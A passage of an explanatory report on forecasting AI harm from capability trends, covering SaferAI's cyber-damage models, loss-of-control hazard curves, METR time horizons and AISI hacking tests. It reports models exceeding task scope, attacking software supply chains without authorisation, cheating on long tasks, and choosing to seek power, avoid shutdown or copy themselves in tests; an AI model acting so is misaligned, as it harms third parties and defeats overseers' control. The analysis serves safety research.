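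As with floods, the tail parameter ξ is the hardest to estimate. The average loss is σ/(1 − ξ), which is 5σ when ξ is 0.8 and 10σ when ξ is 0.9, so a small error in ξ can double the estimated average loss. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) keeps ξ constant across covariate values, partly because letting it vary complicates the statistics.

### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built models of this general kind for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

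Capability enters through two benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The hardest task that an AI system can complete represents its capability. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate every factor for attackers who gain nothing from AI, using past cases and crime data.
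2. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty.
3. Fit a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range.
4. Draw values at random from these distributions, multiply them, and repeat many times to get a distribution of annual damage.

The second step, which links capability to harm, rests entirely on judgment. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in a risk factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which has ten factors at five levels of difficulty. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, a large language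 model simulated five experts, and one human expert reviewed its estimates. SaferAI had tried the approach on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked Cybench to a single step of an attack.

Expected damage was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of late 2025, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could complete every benchmark task. In the ransomware scenario, human experts estimated much larger increases than simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures for decisions without further validation.

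The experts could give any value at each level of difficulty, so SaferAI did not impose the exponential curve above. But the highest level describes AI that nobody had observed when the experts made their estimates.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, uses a simpler index based on whether a capability for helping attackers build destructive worms is widely available. If it is, the experts' median estimate of annual worm damage rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly triples. This model depends on judgment as much as models that extend a slope do.

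### A hazard curve for catastrophe

Some models apply the same idea to a catastrophe that has never happened. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His index F isn't a test score. It runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The monthly hazard is the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and it has the form

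λ = e^(−S) [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt]

Here h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in the world, k(F) is the danger of each further advance, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard.

Gan sets the numbers to match a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development takes 18 months at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same kind of hazard, assigns three-quarters of the cumulative hazard to the last three months. The average monthly hazard is then about 15 times as high in those three months as in the first 15 months. No incident data determine how steep the curve is.

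Such a model can still help compare policies. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), giving safety research more computing power early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. The conclusion about who should give up the computing power is the same in both cases. The level of risk, however, comes from the judgment put into the model, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimated probabilities.

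### Six invented generations of incidents

In an invented example, six generations of AI models, with c from 0 to 5, have 4, 5, 7, 10, 13 and 18 harmful incidents. An analyst fits the curve to these counts to forecast incidents for a generation with c = 9.

Fitting exp(α + βc) by maximum likelihood gives α = 1.35 and β = 0.308, so incidents increase by 36% per generation. The calculation assumes that incidents occur independently, so that each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The fitted curve and three alternatives give these forecasts:

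| Model | Expected incidents at c = 9 | 95% range for the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 9.5 | 7–12 |
| Latest level held | 18 | 12–26 |
| Straight line | 27.5 | 17–38 |
| Exponential curve | 62 | 23–160 |

The wide range for the exponential curve comes mostly from uncertainty in the slope, β. Its standard error is 0.084, and the forecast at c = 9 is 5.6 units from the centre of the data (weighting each generation by its expected count), a distance that multiplies any error in β.

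None of these ranges accounts for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. The straight line fits the six counts nearly as well as the exponential curve, with a difference of only about 1 in the Akaike criterion, but its forecast is less than half the exponential curve's and its range doesn't include 62. Data from a few more generations would show which curve fits better, but a forecaster who has to decide now won't have that data.

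Incidents may also cluster. One flaw in a popular product can cause several incidents, or criminals can copy a successful attack. If every cause produces two incidents, the variance of the count is twice its mean, and if every cause produces four, it is four times the mean. The central forecast stays the same, but the range widens:

| Incidents per cause | 95% range for the expected count | β divided by its standard error |
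|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23–160 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 16–240 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9–430 | 1.8 |

With clusters of four, the rise would no longer be significant in a two-sided 5% test. Six counts are also too few to measure the clustering. If the true ratio of variance to mean were 2, an estimate from six counts could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.6. (The invented counts lie closer to the curve than real ones probably would.)

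### Extra parameters

SaferAI cites nuclear power and aviation as precedents for quantifying risk, and Gan's precedents are mostly in economics. None of the AI work described here appears to compare AI risk models with flood models, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's objection that extra parameters add variance is weaker for common incidents that rise as steeply as the invented ones than for most rivers. If the incidents are independent, β is 3.7 times its standard error, well above the one standard error at which adding a trend to a river's mean breaks even. Omitting capability would be a larger mistake here than including it, unless the incidents were heavily clustered or something else had caused the rise.

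The objection is much stronger for rare catastrophes. Suppose six generations pass without one. A standard 95% upper limit on the expected total over those generations is 3, or 0.5 per generation if the rate is constant. The limit at c = 9 depends almost entirely on the assumed slope, β. It is 3.2 expected catastrophes if β is 0.308 and 104 if β is 1. The analyst cannot distinguish between these slopes from the absence of events, and so has to take β from somewhere else.

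SaferAI faced the same trade-off without citing the hydrologists. It treats the risk factors as independent, but a commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* pointed out that the number of attacks could soar once attacks become very profitable. SaferAI agreed and said it could model such links if it asked experts for more parameters, but it was unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm from estimating them badly. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis make a similar argument about bias and variance, though in their case the variance comes from a short flow record rather than from experts' errors.

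### A relation found only by fitting

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari require a nonstationary model to have a justification from outside the data and to be tested on data not used to fit it. These requirements apply with more force to AI. Physicists can calculate how much more water vapour warmer air holds, but nobody has a comparable law relating benchmark scores to the number of successful cyberattacks.

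A more capable AI system could plausibly increase risk by helping an attacker with more steps. But it can also help defenders find and fix flaws, so for some kinds of harm it is uncertain whether the net effect is to raise or lower risk. SaferAI's models hold defences constant. Their step-by-step structure is still better than a line through incident counts, because a critic can see which step an expert expects AI to change and why. However, SaferAI says it has not yet validated the models against real incidents, so they have not been checked against data that wasn't used to build them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of validation to a lack of data on harm that can be directly linked to AI.

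Another problem with incident counts is that capability has risen along with use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that from 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by more than 80%.

If use doubled with every generation, the six invented counts would imply that incidents per unit of use fell by 32% each time. The forecast for c = 9 would still be 62 if use kept doubling, but about 4 if use stopped growing after the sixth generation. The exponential curve gives 62 in both cases because it includes the effect of use in the effect of capability.

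Analysts can correct for some of this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides counts by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven by autonomous cars, and adjusts for late reporting and for swings in public attention. Its main source, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Those incidents cover many kinds of system and harm, so few are available for estimating any one curve, and every correction adds assumptions.

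### Forecasting the covariate

Like a flood model based on annual rainfall, an AI risk model needs a future value of its covariate, but this is less of a problem for release decisions because developers can test a system before they release it. Murray and colleagues want their models to support claims of the form "if a system scores above X, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Someone deciding whether to release that system already knows its score and doesn't need to forecast c.

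A risk forecast for a particular year needs a forecast of capability. Capability is certainly rising, which makes its direction easier to predict than that of annual rainfall, but its speed is less certain. The three-year forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was 4.5 units on its main data and about 3.8 when the analysis covered a longer period. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares two curves that give similar projections until July 2026, after which one rises faster and faster and the other levels off.

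In the invented example, uncertainty about c matters less than uncertainty about β. The forecast falls from 62 to 45 if c is 8 instead of 9, and rises to 84 if c is 10. If the forecast of c has a standard error of one unit, the 95% range widens from 23–160 to roughly 20–200.

The index can also stop tracking capability once AI systems complete every task on Cybench and BountyBench. Further improvement then can't raise their scores, although it may let attackers do more. Urban area reaches a similar limit only when the whole basin is urban. SaferAI says its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach, and plans to add more realistic tests and incident reports.

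### False confidence

The straight line in the example understates uncertainty in the way Koutsoyiannis and Montanari warned about, because its range of 17–38 excludes the values that exponential growth would produce.

SaferAI's human experts gave total damage a distribution with heavier tails at higher capabilities, which is appropriate for systems that nobody has seen. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, whose distributions had no such pattern.

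Multiplying the factors can also hide uncertainty. If each of SaferAI's four factors is uncertain by a multiple of 2 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a multiple of 4. If all four errors have the same cause, such as a general underestimate of AI, the multiple is 16. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by taking all the factors in each random draw from the same expert, which preserves the differences between optimists and pessimists. That does not help if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

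But leaving capability out can also create false confidence. The constant-rate model has the narrowest range in the example, 7–12, and both of the latest counts are above it. Lins and Cohn were inclined to prefer simple models like this one, but here the flaw, though easy to understand, is too serious to ignore.

### No long record to fall back on

Koutsoyiannis could support his case for persistence with centuries of Nile water levels, but AI has no similar record. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses an international incident monitor whose data begin in January 2018, when it recorded about 20 incidents a month. The monthly count had peaked at 844 by early 2024. Nobody can tell from one such rise how much incident rates naturally vary, or what level they would return to.

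If AI incidents had a Hurst coefficient of 0.8, six generations would contain about as much information on the mean as two independent ones. No one knows whether 0.8 is sensible, because there are no older records or comparable technologies to estimate it from with confidence. Widening a stationary forecast by the right amount would therefore require almost as much judgment as choosing β.

SaferAI's estimate of cybercrime without AI is the closest these models come to a stationary baseline. It draws largely on statistics from two or three years, and ransom payments and recovery costs can vary widely from year to year. The data are also incomplete, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal successful attacks. Even this baseline is possible only because cybercrime is older than capable AI, whereas loss of human control has no earlier rate to hold constant.

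## Whether AI capability trends and their link to harm have held

A capability-indexed risk model that forecasts harm for a future year relies on two relations, one between time and capability and one between capability and harm. Researchers have measured the first often enough to test it. Evidence on the second is much thinner, and some of it conflicts.

### METR's task-length trend

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. They gave the tasks to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and fitted a curve to each model's results:

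p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five, k is about 0.86, and a model completes about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, that 12% may matter more than the horizon.

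The horizon grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. (METR first published a figure of 212 days, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) records.) The slope is about ten standard errors from zero, far above the one standard error at which a trend breaks even. But the confidence interval reflects only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, so it does not allow for a change in the growth rate.

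To check the trend, Kwa and colleagues fitted it to only the models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. They also saw signs of faster recent growth. o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Extending the long-run trend, they predicted that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

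### Three later models

The table compares the measured time horizons of later models with three forecasts that start from o3's 110 minutes: no further progress, doubling every 207 days, and doubling every 143 days. The measurements come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for GPT-5, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

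| Model and release date | Held at o3's level | 207-day doubling | 143-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 2 h 41 min | 3 h 10 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 3 h 51 min | 5 h 23 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 h 50 min | 4 h 55 min | 7 h 40 min | about 12 h |
| Typical error | factor of 3.4 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.4 | |

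Four months ahead, the forecasts did about equally well. Ten months ahead, the forecast that held capability at its latest level was too low by a factor of 6.5, compared with 2.4 for the long-run trend and 1.6 for the faster one. The rainfall test had the opposite result: extending a 30-year trend gave worse forecasts than a simple average. Annual rainfall maximums vary a lot and drift slowly, whereas AI horizons more than tripled in a typical year.

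Three models are a small sample, and METR enlarged its set of tasks before it tested the last one. The estimate for that model is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 207-day forecast would have been nearly right at the lower limit and too low by a factor of 13 at the upper limit. A forecast that held capability constant would have been badly wrong at either limit.

Expert judgment also fell behind. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest horizon that models would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. At the old rate, that rise would have taken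 nearly nine months. By March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

METR later revised its fit too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days that does not overlap the original one. The two rates imply very different futures: over two years, horizons would grow about 12-fold at the old rate and 50-fold at the new one. There is a plausible cause for the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several capability measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. (These are models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.)

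Cyber forecasts had the same problem. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises the growth expected over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Newer models then exceeded the projections.

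In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks of a working year, follows METR's rule of leaving out models above that limit. This removes poor measurements but also the models that have improved most, so the fitted slope may be too shallow. Cheating causes an error in the other direction. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

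### A faster pace at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that the trend had changed again. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

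The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it strengthens the estimate.

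If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, extending the old trend from October 2025 would have predicted 53% of the next year's gain. At 1.4 times, it would have predicted 71%. Holding capability constant would have predicted none of the gain. As with the projections of heavy rain, extending the trend is more accurate whenever the true change is more than half the predicted change. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1 times the old rate, is well above half.

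A forecaster might now want to extend the acceleration too. METR attributes most of it, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with the research, which is a reason to expect it to continue. Urban area and carbon dioxide do not speed up their own growth in this way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace, and notes that the staff themselves report about twelve times. If the speed-up compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

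That extrapolation has an extra parameter, estimated from a single change of pace whose size is uncertain. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring two years' worth of old progress, or about four years' worth if the pace doubles again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but forecasters have no earlier case of the same process from which to estimate how far the acceleration will go.

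The trend also applies to a limited kind of work. On 20 November METR released new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

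### From none to every run

The most direct evidence on the second link comes from testing successive models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to compromise it, but the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

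No method that used only the success rate could have predicted this. In a hypothetical test where a model fails all ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success is 26%, and the next model's chance could be anything. A series of zeros gives no trend to extrapolate, which is also true of the six generations without a catastrophe in the worked example.

Partial progress is more informative because the number of steps completed can rise for several model generations before the first complete success, so analysts can extrapolate from it while the success rate is still zero. On an earlier and easier network that takes 32 steps to compromise, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts.

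The same step between generations had very different effects on other tests. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra four grades of hacking challenge on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Grade of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
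| Elite | 0% | 0% |

More capability clearly meant more success on the first three grades of challenge. A real attack might resemble any of the four grades, but an analyst would get a much steeper slope from the easy challenges than from the medium ones, and no slope from the elite ones.

### Capability and actual harm

These tests measure what a model could do under favourable conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its simulated networks lack active defenders. Actual harm does not necessarily rise with the test results.

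AI can help people find software flaws faster, but attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws on record. If AI doubled the number of flaws recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would also double, from 500 to 1,000 (all figures are invented).

Harm could grow even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed the same, because the number exploited would double along with the number of flaws, from 500 to 1,000. A forecast that kept the number exploited at 500 would be half the actual number. A forecast that kept the share constant and updated the number of flaws would be right, and one that assumed more capable AI would raise the share would be too high. The share could still rise later, because attackers would have had less time to exploit the newest flaws. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage,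 since exploiting one flaw in a widely used product can do more harm than exploiting hundreds of others.

Tests disagree on whether more capable models exceed their instructions more or less often. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Training, which developers can change from one model to the next, may affect this kind of harm more than capability does.

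A model can also cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of this work relates counts of real incidents to a capability index across many models, which would be needed to estimate the slope of a capability-indexed risk model. Comparing two generations can show at most the direction of the relationship, and the models differ in training and safeguards as well as capability.

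### Forecasting rare behaviour in one model

Another line of research avoids the problem by holding capability fixed. A developer may test a model with a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict from the small test how bad the worst cases will be in deployment.

Their starting point is that a query which produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if someone repeats it often enough. They therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Then they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the flood distributions described earlier:

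1. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

The straight line comes from assuming that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which is the generalised extreme value distribution with its shape parameter ξ set to zero. The method therefore avoids estimating ξ, the parameter hydrologists find hardest to estimate, but it is wrong if the tail has a different shape.

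If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the assumption means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same fraction. In an invented example, the fraction is two-thirds:

| Queries, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

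A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the harmful behaviour, but a deployment with a million queries would probably include a query that produces it about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger, held-back sets of queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while theirs did so 34% of the time.

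The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Each line is based on only ten scores, so one unusual query can change its slope a lot.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere when given different instructions for its role. Their average error in predicting the highest probability of such a choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Their error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, and may behave differently when they act freely.

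This extrapolation is stationary because the model does not change and every query, in the test or in deployment, is an independent draw from the same distribution. It extends from common events to rarer ones, as when an engineer estimates a 500-year flood from 68 years of data. The forecast does not depend on time, and it needs no capability index because there is only one model.

The method therefore fails as a stationary flood model does if the distribution changes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They tested neither case, and their largest deployments were only a thousand times the size of the test. A new model would also have its own tail. A developer could repeat the test on each new model, much like updating a stationary model, but the old model's line does not predict the new model's.

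### What an index adds, and what it distorts

The strongest argument for including capability is that past harm is almost no guide to abilities that no earlier model had. AISI's hardest network is the clearest example, because GPT-5.6 Sol's recorded attempts there all failed. The growth in METR's time horizons also supports the argument, since it shows that a risk model fitted to last year's AI soon describes the wrong systems. For forecasts more than a few months ahead, leaving out capability growth has been a large and avoidable error.

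But this only justifies treating capability as a changing input. It does not show that harm rises by a constant percentage for each unit of a capability index, as the exponential curve assumes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree always represents the same amount of warming.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if harm depends on how difficult a task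 AI can manage, an analyst who used the first increase to estimate how harm rises with the time horizon would badly underestimate the effect of the second.

An index can also become a less accurate measure of the work it stands for. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reports that the gap is widening, so a risk model whose slope was estimated when the gap was narrower would predict too much harm. A constant gap would matter little, because if the index is the logarithm of the horizon, dividing every horizon by 33 changes the model's intercept but not its slope.

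How much this matters probably depends on the kind of harm. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so cyberattacks resemble the checkable tasks behind METR's trend. Harms that depend on long projects with unclear feedback are closer to the work on which AI has lagged, so a benchmark index is likely to rise faster than the danger of those harms.
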